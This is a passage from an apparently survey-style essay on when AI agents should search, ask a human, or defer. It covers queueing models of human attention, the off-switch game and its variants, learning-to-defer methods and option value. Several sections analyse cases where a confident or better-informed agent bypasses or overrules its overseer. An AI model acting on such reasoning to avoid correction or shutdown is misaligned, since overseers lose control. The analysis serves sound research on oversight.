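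Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the fact, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, that *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because the fact is missing or because the agent overlooked it. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 percent after one failure, 14 percent after two and 4 percent after four.

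Theorem 1 of the paper covers an agent with no other work left. The agent needs to track only how many searches have failed, and it compares that number with two thresholds. One tells it when to stop searching and ask. The other applies once it has asked and is waiting for the manager. It should then keep searching as long as

*q*(*k*) · (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the fee for the answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. In the paper's example, *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so success saves 3. After four failures, the next search has a 0.043 chance of success, so its expected saving is 0.043 × 3, or about 0.13, which is more than *c*. After five failures, the expected saving is only 0.07, so the agent waits without searching.

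The fee for interrupting the manager does not affect this second threshold, because the agent has already incurred it. But it strongly affects when the agent asks. With a fee of 1.5, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. It asks after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. Once several searches have failed, each further failure cuts the chance of success by about half, so the fee has to roughly double to justify another search.

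When the fee for asking is 60, the agent searches a sixth time before it asks. It would stop after five searches if its question were already waiting. The sixth search has only a 2.2 percent chance of success, but success would save the 60 as well as the 3. The search is therefore worth about 1.4, which is more than the 1.1 cost of the search and the period it takes.

### Why a good agent may ask more often

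Theorem 2 of the paper gives the conditions under which having other work makes it better for an agent to ask earlier. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the fact, *w*, *κ* and *η* are all 1, *c* is 0.1, and *a* is 0.5. An agent that asks first still searches if the manager turns out to be unavailable. If *p* is 0.5, the expected costs of the two best plans are as follows.

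| | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work raises the expected cost of both plans, but by twice as much for searching first. If the search succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent needs another period to do the work. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the manager. An agent that asks first needs the extra period only when the manager is unavailable and the search then succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The extra work therefore switches the better plan from searching first to asking first, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. With these costs, the switch occurs for any *p* between 0.42 and 0.525.

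Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. If an agent with one unit of work could not search after asking, asking first would cost 4.00 and searching first 3.60, so it would search first. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking first costs 3.55, so it asks first. The manager again answers 75 percent of the time instead of 50. On average, delay costs fall by 0.75 and search costs by 0.05, while interruption fees rise by 0.50 and the cost of answers by 0.25.

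The net saving is only 0.05, and it depends on estimating *κ*, the burden of an interruption, correctly. If *κ* were above 1.1 instead of 1, the agent should search first. A designer who slightly underestimates how much people dislike interruptions would therefore build an agent that asks too soon.

Wang and colleagues checked whether these effects persist when an agent can search repeatedly and has up to three units of work. Adding a unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88 percent of the settings they tried. Allowing withdrawal reduced the total cost in every setting and also increased the number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of them. They conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

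### When several agents share one person

A question from an agent interrupts the human and takes time to answer. If one person oversees several agents, each answer also makes the other agents wait. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of continuously running agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, because one supervisor cannot review every decision of a whole fleet. *Calm Agent* (2026), which proposes an interface for people who attend to their agents only now and then, notes that individually reasonable requests can still arrive all at once. Grouping them reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent question. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents already follow escalation rules with thresholds that staff can change when few people are on duty.

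A simple way to manage the queue would be to score each question by its urgency and by the agent's chance of finding the answer itself, then always answer the question with the highest score. The paper proves that no such score is optimal if it uses only facts about the task itself, the human's availability and the cost of an answer. The counterexample has three tasks with no other work left and a human who can answer one question in every period:

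| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first, at an expected cost of 6.100 against 6.135 for starting with B. If C is also waiting, the human should start with B, at an expected cost of 7.360 against 7.650 for starting with A. Answering A first would very probably leave both B and C needing the human. If the human answers B while A's agent searches, that search will probably succeed, and the human can turn to C in the next period. A would therefore need a higher score than B in the first case and a lower score in the second, although neither task has changed.

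Such reversals were rare among 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks. The third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0 percent of the sets, and changed which of them the best plan answered first in 0.8 percent. A well-designed score could therefore still work well.

The paper's own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, estimates the cost added when tasks share one human. For each pair of tasks, it computes the lowest expected cost when they share a human, then subtracts what they would cost with a human each. Suppose two agents can only wait for an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the human is available half the time. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the added cost is 2. The method sums these added costs over all pairs to estimate future costs, and in each period it picks the plan with the lowest estimated total.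 It is optimal when at most two tasks still lack the fact they need. When no further search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

### Tests in simulation and with language models

Wang and colleagues compared the method with simpler rules on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough that the optimum can be computed exactly.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
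|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent plans as if it had its own human | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the three simple rules comes from weighing searches against questions properly within each task. Accounting for the other agents saves a further 1.1 percent on average in these small sets. This saving grows with the number of tasks, and was 12.1 percent in simulation with 48 tasks.

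The simple rules fail in different conditions. Asking without searching did 6.3 percent worse than the optimum when the human was always available, but 60.1 percent worse when the human was available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did worst when the human was always available, because it delayed questions the human could have answered immediately.

In a second test, OpenAI's model gpt-6.1-sol carried out the tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit it didn't know. Before learning the limit, it could extract the suppliers' current quotes and calculate their full prices. A search returned six documents, at least five of which were decoys, such as superseded requirements and drafts. A script played the human and always gave the correct limit. The test included ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings.

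| Human available | Cost of a search | Pairwise prices | Each agent plans alone | Never search | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination between the agents made a large difference only when the human's time was scarce and the cost of searching was high. In that case, a search had a 24 percent chance of saving an agent 4.5 in waiting and answering, so its expected value to that agent was 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. Agents that planned alone therefore never searched. But a successful search also freed the human for the other three tasks, and with pairwise prices the agents made 3.6 searches per set.

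The average saving over planning alone in this setting was 11.2 percent, but the standard deviation across the ten sets was 27.2 percent, so the trial by itself is weak evidence. A simulation of the model with 5,000 sets gives an average saving of 9.4 percent, which is stronger evidence.

The language models chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the limit. But a separate controller decided when each agent searched, worked or asked, so the trial tested the controller's schedule rather than the models' own judgment about when to ask.

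### What the agent must already know

In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct. Outdated records would make searching less attractive. In the earlier example of an agent with no other work, the loss was 3.10 for searching first and 3.30 for asking first. If acting on a wrong fact loses 20 and the human is always right, the agent should ask first once more than 4 percent of the facts it finds are wrong.

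The human may also be wrong or not know. If the disk agent asks someone who sees only the label "test", the answer will be no better than the agent's own guess, but in the model it would still settle the question. The model also leaves out the option of acting on a guess and repairing the damage later, which sometimes takes less work than searching or asking.

The controller also needs to know *p*, *α* and *a*. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong values on 144 of the four-task sets. Halving *p*, raising it by half, lowering *α* by a quarter or shifting *a* by 0.2 increased the average excess cost from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent. The worst single case rose from 1.76 to 10.26 percent when the controller underestimated how often the human was available. With that error, agents planning alone did better on average than agents using pairwise prices.

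These errors are moderate, but an overconfident agent could make much larger ones. In the example where an agent waiting for the manager gives up after five failed searches, it starts out 60 percent sure that the records hold the answer (*p* = 0.6). If it started out 99.9 percent sure, it would give up only after fourteen. An agent that was completely sure would never give up, because the formula would give the next search the same chance of success after any number of failures. The paper excludes *p* = 1 for this reason.

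The human's availability is also independent from one period to the next, and the tasks' searches succeed or fail independently. But real people often check in for a while, answer several questions and leave. Agents' needs can also coincide, as when a power cut makes many driverless cars request remote help at once. An estimate of the value of the human's attention based on ordinary days would then be too low.

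Finally, every agent in the model knows from the start exactly which fact it lacks and cannot finish the task without it. The disk agent would never enter this process, because it believes it already got what it needs from the label.

The prompt in the language-model trial also told the agents that only an approved document, issued by the buyer for this exact purchase and its current revision, set the limit. One set of six documents included four marked "approved", with limits of 5, 7, 10 and 13 days. One was an old revision, one belonged to another purchase, one came from a supplier, and only the 10-day document was binding. An agent that checked only for the word "approved" could have stopped at any of the four and counted the search as a success, and the controller would have had no reason to send a question to the human. Benchmarks of clarifying questions test whether language models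 notice such gaps without this kind of help.

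## When handing the decision to a human helps

Wang and colleagues' model leaves out human mistakes. Such mistakes do more damage when an agent defers than when it asks, because an agent that defers has to follow the human's decision.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference with a robot, a human and an off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is considering an action without knowing *U*, the action's value to her. She knows *U* but cannot fully describe her preferences to the robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The outcome is worth *U* if the action goes ahead and 0 if the robot is switched off.

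Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game, although about shutdown, fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human.

A human who always chooses correctly lets the action go ahead exactly when *U* is at least 0. The gain from deferring to her is therefore

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain from deferring is again the value of information, with the human's decision in place of an observation. The robot in effect uses her knowledge of whether *U* is positive. As in Good's theorem, the gain cannot be negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might help or might do harm.

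Suppose an action is worth 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 on average. If the robot defers to a human who allows the action only when it is worth 4, the average is 2.4. The robot should therefore defer if consulting her reduces the average by less than 2.0.

Suppose the human blocks a good action with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring then gives 2.4(1 − *e*) − 2.0*e*, or 2.4 − 4.4*e*, which is less than the 0.4 from acting alone when *e* is above about 0.45.

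| Human | Average payoff from deferring |
|---|---|
| Always right | 2.4 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 1.52 |
| Wrong 45% of the time | 0.42 |
| Allows everything | 0.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.2 |
| Blocks everything | 0 |

The last three humans treat good and bad actions alike, as anyone who cannot tell them apart must. If such a human allows the action with probability *q*, deferring gives 0.4*q*, which is never more than the robot gets by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch-off that is unrelated to *U* with a lightning strike.

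With a perfect judge, the gain from deferring grows with the robot's doubt. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1, deferring gains 0.004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.08 when it is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2. A robot with no doubt gains nothing, and it will bypass any human who might make a mistake. The disk agent that is certain of the label "test" expects 10 from deleting. If it thought the human wrongly protects one test copy in a hundred, it would expect only 9.9 from deferring.

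The theory mostly treats the robot as uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that a robot could know this exactly and still make a disastrous choice because it lacked a fact that the human had. The disk agent may know that its user values live data, but it is wrong about the volume.

Making an agent very unsure of everything can make it less useful, even if it defers more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy hint of each customer's preferences, and the designer can make it trust the hint less than the hint's accuracy warrants. The extra doubt gave the robot more reason to wait for the customer, but the robot served customers best when it gave the hint its proper weight. The loss from too much doubt was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

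### Humans who make mistakes

A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deferring depends on a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. In their model of a fallible human, she allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means more errors. With *β* = 2, she wrongly blocks the action worth 4 in 12 percent of cases and wrongly allows the action worth −5 in 8 percent. Deferring to her gives 1.96.

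Under this formula, the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. This seems reasonable if she knows the facts but doesn't always pay attention, but it is wrong if she lacks a fact. A human who sees only the label "test" will approve deleting live data, however valuable the data is.

Wängberg and colleagues drop both this formula and the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. In their version, only five numbers matter: the probability *p* that the action is good, its average gain *g* when it is good, its average loss *b* when it is bad, and the probabilities *r*<sub>g</sub> and *r*<sub>b</sub> that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring gives

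*p* · *r*<sub>g</sub> · *g* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*<sub>b</sub>) · *b*

Deferring beats acting alone when the harm the human prevents, (1 − *p*) · *r*<sub>b</sub> · *b*, exceeds the benefit she blocks, *p* · (1 − *r*<sub>g</sub>) · *g*. (The theorem as printed has an error in its last term, but the proof is correct there.)

The value of deferring can depend heavily on which mistakes the human makes. For the disk volume, deferring gives 9.5*r*<sub>g</sub> − 50(1 − *r*<sub>b</sub>), where *r*<sub>g</sub> is the share of harmless deletions the human approves and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the share of harmful ones she blocks. Leaving the volume alone gives 0. Suppose one administrator approves every deletion of a test copy but fails to block the deletion of one live volume in five. She is right 99 percent of the time, yet deferring to her averages −0.5. Another administrator blocks every deletion of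 a live volume but also blocks half of the harmless deletions. He is right only 52.5 percent of the time, but deferring to him averages 4.75.

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent confident in its action will defer to a human only if the human's answers are rarely misleading. In an example Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or let her decide. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10. Deferring to a reliable Alice has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, and it remains the better choice until about 31 percent of her answers are misleading. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking gives 40 and deferring to a reliable Alice gives 40.5, so deferring loses its advantage when just 1.2 percent of her answers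 are misleading. An answer might mislead Rob because he misheard it, or because Alice was lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers gives up the freedom to ignore the answer. If 2 percent of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob gets 39.7 by deferring and 40 by only asking, because after asking he books the hotel whatever she says. The gap between asking and deferring is widest with someone who is usually wrong. In the example with payoffs of 4 and −5, deferring to a human who errs 90 percent of the time gives −1.56. An agent that knows her error rate can ask, do the opposite of what she advises and get 1.96.

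One could reply that Rob is right to overrule Alice if she is more likely to be mistaken than he is. Neth agrees, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to make agents defer without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If agents overrule humans whenever they are confident enough, designers have to get the agents' initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The disk agent supports Neth's argument, since an agent that wrongly rules out live data will also treat a correct "no" as a mistake.

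Neth also questions whether agents will value learning, since they may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. For example, exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so an agent has good reason to doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Both objections concern agents that follow an explicit decision rule. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule, which also limits how far the original theorem applies to them.

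### When each knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the robot can then have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

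| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, a user on version 1.0 blocks the code, because it is worth −1 to her on average, and a user on version 2.0 allows it, because it is worth 2 on average. Always deferring is therefore worth 1 on average. The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking and to defer only when it has written code for version 2.0.

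| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant always runs the code | 0.5 |
| It always defers | 1 |
| It runs code for 1.0 at once and defers on code for 2.0 | 1.75 |
| It tells the user which version the code suits, then defers | 2 |

The assistant acts without asking the user when a mistake would be mild, which earns it the payoff of 3 that a user on version 1.0 would otherwise have blocked. The last plan is the best, but it requires a way for the assistant to share what it knows.

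Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal plan if the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't know. If the human has nothing to add to what the agent knows, never deferring is optimal. However, an agent can defer less when the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant defers on only one of its two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

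Letting the agent send a wider range of messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can provably make the agent defer in fewer cases. Better messages can make it possible to run the code in a better set of situations, but doing so may require the agent to act alone more often. Always deferring is guaranteed to be among the best plans only if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. A designer therefore can't assume that letting an agent attach a short explanation to each request will make it defer more.

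The agent in these examples bypasses the human for the human's benefit, but Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, so a plan that maximizes them may not be what she wants. Their model also has no penalty for getting human feedback and lasts only a single round.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for each question and another for the human's work in overseeing the action. It also shows why a request without details may be of little use. If the agent asks in every situation, the human learns nothing from the request and has to apply the same correction to situations that only the agent can tell apart. She can narrow down which situation they are in when the agent asks only in some of them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to tasks with many steps, where the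 agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask. There the agent's reason to accept oversight comes from rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Learning when to defer

These games assume that the agent already knows how often the human errs. Learning to defer estimates this from records of past cases that include the correct answer and the human's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method much of its present form. They train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. When all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to defer if

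max<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(expert is right | *x*)

where *x* is what the model sees. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is right.

The expert may also have information that is missing from *x*. Suppose a group of patients look identical to the model, and 60 percent of them are healthy. If doctors who have examined such patients are right 90 percent of the time, the model should defer on the whole group, even without data on what the doctors noticed. An agent can therefore learn from the records that humans can distinguish cases that look identical to it.

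Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rule for when to defer as a single model by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. On each case, training rewards the model for giving probability to the correct answer and, if the expert was right, to "defer" as well. Training the two parts together lets a model of limited size concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong.

One study tested a method for deciding when a model should defer to an expert, using small photographs of ten kinds of object and a simulated expert that was perfect on some kinds and guessed on the rest. On average, the method scored about 1 percentage point higher than a system that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten kinds, it scored 70.1 percent against 62.3 percent. In another test, the simulated expert drew its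 answers from those of real annotators and was right 95.2 percent of the time. The method reached 96.3 percent, while the system with separate estimates reached 95.1 percent, no better than the expert alone.

A combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. On a set of tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless posts in African-American English were flagged as offensive than other harmless posts. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the system with separate confidence estimates chose between them.

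The experiments count every mistake equally, although the theory allows for unequal losses. The difference would matter for the disk agent. A model that always answers "test copy" is right 95 percent of the time, so a rule trained only on accuracy would not defer to a human who is right 94 percent of the time. With the actual losses, and before any fee, deferring to her averages 5.9, while deleting every volume averages −40.5.

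### Asking for what the human sees

When an agent defers, it discards whatever it knows that the human doesn't. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this loses half of the achievable accuracy. There are two yes-or-no features and four equally likely labels, one for each combination of the features. The machine sees only one feature, such as a summary of a patient's vital signs, and the human sees only the other, such as what the patient has told her. Each can narrow the answer to two labels and has to guess between them, so accuracy is 50 percent whether the machine decides or defers. If the human tells the machine her feature, the machine knows both and is right every time.

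The 50 percent limit assumes that the human and the machine both guess at random. If the human instead always guesses as if the machine's feature were 0, she is right whenever it is 0. The machine observes this feature, so it can defer in exactly those cases, which raises the team's accuracy to 75 percent. No deferral rule can do better here, so asking is still at least 25 points more accurate than deferring.

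Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative "learning to ask". It uses a standard model that works alone, an enriched model that also receives information from the human, and a rule that chooses between them. Let *L*<sub>alone</sub>(*x*) be the expected loss of the standard model on a case that looks like *x*, and *L*<sub>asked</sub>(*x*) the expected loss of the enriched model, averaged over what the human might say. The best rule is to ask when

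*L*<sub>alone</sub>(*x*) − *L*<sub>asked</sub>(*x*) > *τ*

If the agent can ask questions without penalty or limit, the threshold *τ* is 0. If it may ask about at most a share *β* of cases, *τ* rises until only the share *β* with the largest expected improvement exceeds it.

The cases where a human helps most are often not the ones that are hardest for the model. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's scans are blurred. The model errs on 40 percent of them alone and on 38 percent with a doctor's comments, because the doctor can't read them either. Another tenth are clear, but the diagnosis depends on the patient's history. The model errs on 20 percent of these alone and on 5 percent with the doctor's comments. If it can ask about only one scan in ten, it should ask about the second group, which would lower its overall error rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the blurred scans.

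The researchers compared learning to ask with learning to defer on two tasks. One was synthetic, with four features and four labels, and a simulated human used two of the features while the machine used the other two. Learning to ask was substantially more accurate when the system could consult the human on more than half of the cases. When the system asked about every case, the enriched model outperformed the simulated human by roughly 20 percent.

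At every level of questioning, training all three parts of the system together gave better results than deferring. Training the enriched model first gave worse results than deferring when the system could ask about no more than 30 percent of cases, because the system relied on the human's information and its standard model was poor. On the other task, adding a penalty for each question during training raised this version's accuracy by up to 16 percent.

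That task used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. The system had to decide whether the patient was free of all four. When the human's input was only "healthy" or "not healthy", learning to ask did no better than learning to defer, and neither did much better than the human alone. When the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, learning to ask was up to about 5 percent more accurate than learning to defer.

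This is weaker evidence for asking than it first appears. The system beat both the human alone and the machine alone only when it consulted the human on at least 95 percent of cases. The richer input also combined the opinions of several physicians, while the verdict was a single random draw based on those opinions, so some of the improvement may come from having more opinions, whatever form they took. No physician answered questions during the experiment.

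*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes paying for an expert's answer from using that answer unchanged. In ordinary learning to defer, consulting an expert is worthwhile only if using the answer unchanged would reduce the expected loss by more than the fee. An expert who always estimates 10 percent too high may fail this test and still be worth consulting, because a system that has learned of this bias can correct for it.

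### Designing an agent for the cases it will receive

Often a human decides whether to hand a task to an agent, and the agent cannot ask her what she knows. Greenwood and colleagues studied how to design the agent for this arrangement, using their world of sixteen equally likely situations. In their shopping example, the correct action is the highest price the buyer should pay, and the table gives it for each situation. The human sees only the row, and the agent sees only the column. The loss is the squared difference between the chosen action and the correct one.

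| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The human's best choice is the average of her row. This choice is always right in row 3, but in each of the other rows her average loss is 272. The obvious design is for the machine to choose the average of its column. The human would then hand it rows 1, 2 and 4 and keep row 3.

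But if she never hands over row 3, the machine doesn't need to account for it. Without that row, the numbers in each column are much closer together, and the machine can choose the average of the other three.

| Machine's design | Average loss working alone | Average loss of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all four rows | 202 | 54.5 |
| Averages only rows 1, 2 and 4 | 268 | 5.3 |

The machine that performs worse on its own produces far better results when paired with the human. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best design always amounts to choosing which of the human's groups the machine should handle. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but they found efficient methods for some cases, such as when one side sees only a few features. A designer could also release a machine, observe when people use it, redesign it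 for those uses and repeat. This often performed quite well in simulations, but it can settle on a design that is not the best.

The method relies on the human knowing which of her groups the machine does better in. She might learn this from experience, but a mistake does more harm with the specialized machine. If she hands over row 3 by accident, the average loss there is 1,049 with the specialized machine, compared with 590 with the general one.

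Even the best division of labour leaves a loss of 5.3. The row and column together identify the exact situation, so if the human could tell the machine her row, the loss would be zero. Greenwood and colleagues argue that sharing such information is often impractical, because people cannot put all their preferences into words and machines cannot summarize every market trend in a form that people can use.

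### Choosing what to show the human

An agent can also improve a human's decision by giving them information first. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what information, or "advice", to show that expert. The expert can be a person or another model, and the advice might be a retrieved document or extra transaction details. The system makes both choices before it sees the advice.

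For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest sum of expected loss and advice fee. It then adds the expert's own fee and picks the expert with the lowest total. The value of advice depends on who receives it, since a document that corrects one expert's mistake may contain nothing new for another.

Suppose the human who oversees the disk agent sees only the label "test", but could recognize live data from a list of project names that means nothing to the agent. Consulting her lowers the payoff by 4 and brings no benefit unless she has the list. If the agent can send her the list, which lowers the payoff by 1 more, deferring averages 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. This is better than leaving the volume alone, but slightly worse than the 5.0 from backing it up and deleting it.

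Training a system to choose an expert and decide whether to get advice can teach it to pick the wrong expert. A natural approach is to give each choice its own training loss and multiply the two. Suppose one expert's total penalty is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another's is 0.20 either way. The system should pick the first expert and skip the advice. But with one common type of loss, training scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, and lower scores are better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second because the first has a high penalty with advice, even though the system would never have requested that advice.

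Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating how often each combination of expert and advice fails. They start with a reference expert, whose answer without advice appears in every training record. If the reference expert is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a combination errs 10 percent of the time when that expert is right and 60 percent when that expert is wrong, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent. In two tests, on document retrieval and on acquiring sensitive features, the version trained with all the advice had the lowest average loss at every fee tried.

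Methods that learn when to defer, when to ask or what to show rely on records in which the right answer eventually became known. This is a problem when the critical case is rare. If 5 percent of volumes labelled "test" hold live data, there is a 36 percent chance that a set of 20 records contains no live volume, and an 8 percent chance for a set of 50. In a set with no live volumes, "test copy" is always the right answer. The model appears never to err on these volumes, so the estimated benefit of consulting a human about them is zero, even if the human would have recognized live data every time.

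## Caution and asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Records of rare critical cases often exist only because someone once made a mistake. When a single mistake can permanently destroy data or injure someone, an agent cannot build such records by trial and error. It can postpone the irreversible step or ask someone who already knows what is safe.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs, and Claude Henry analyzed irreversible investments the same year. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later has a reason to delay an irreversible step. The gain from keeping the choice open until then is called option value. Many economists say "quasi-option value" instead, because an older concept also called option value depends on people's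 attitudes to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short version of the argument. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or next year, and development is permanent. If she waits, she will find out whether developing is better than preserving. If *U* is what developing next year would gain over preserving, then

option value = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

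This is the same expression as the gain from deferring to a perfect human in the off-switch game. Fisher admits that he and other cost-benefit analysts had long ignored it by replacing the uncertain future benefit with its average.

Suppose an irreversible act pays 6 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise, and waiting lowers the payoff by 1.

| Plan | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 | 0.4 |
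| Wait, learn the truth, then act only if it is good | 0.6 × 6 − 1 | 2.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |

The option value is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, well above the 1 that the agent loses by waiting. If no news comes, the agent has lost that 1 and faces the same odds as before, so waiting is worthwhile when the chance of news is above 1/3.2, or about 31 percent.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if new information will distinguish the good case from the bad one. Fisher makes the same point about the landowner, whose option to postpone has value only because she learns by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay has no benefit if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

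Suppose the disk agent leaves a volume labelled "test" alone for a week and watches for activity. If people write to live volumes every day, a quiet week is strong evidence that nobody needs this one. But if live volumes hold accounts that somebody opens once a quarter, they will usually be quiet for a week too, and the agent will have learned very little.

Waiting can also do lasting harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing controls may avoid wasted spending but lets warming continue. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines decisions in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, which can remove the reason to delay. An agent would face such a decision if it could find out whether anyone needs a volume only by deleting it.

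In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) asked participants to make one choice now and another later, and varied how much information they would receive in between. The data strongly support Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today. The prediction is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, and can fail when the decision maker also chooses how much to invest.

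### Asking a mentor instead of trying everything

An agent that faces a long series of risky choices needs a rule for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with a mentor, who shows what she would do whenever the agent asks. In each round *t*, the agent receives an input *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and chooses an action *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, or asks. The payoff *μ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The agent tries to maximize the product

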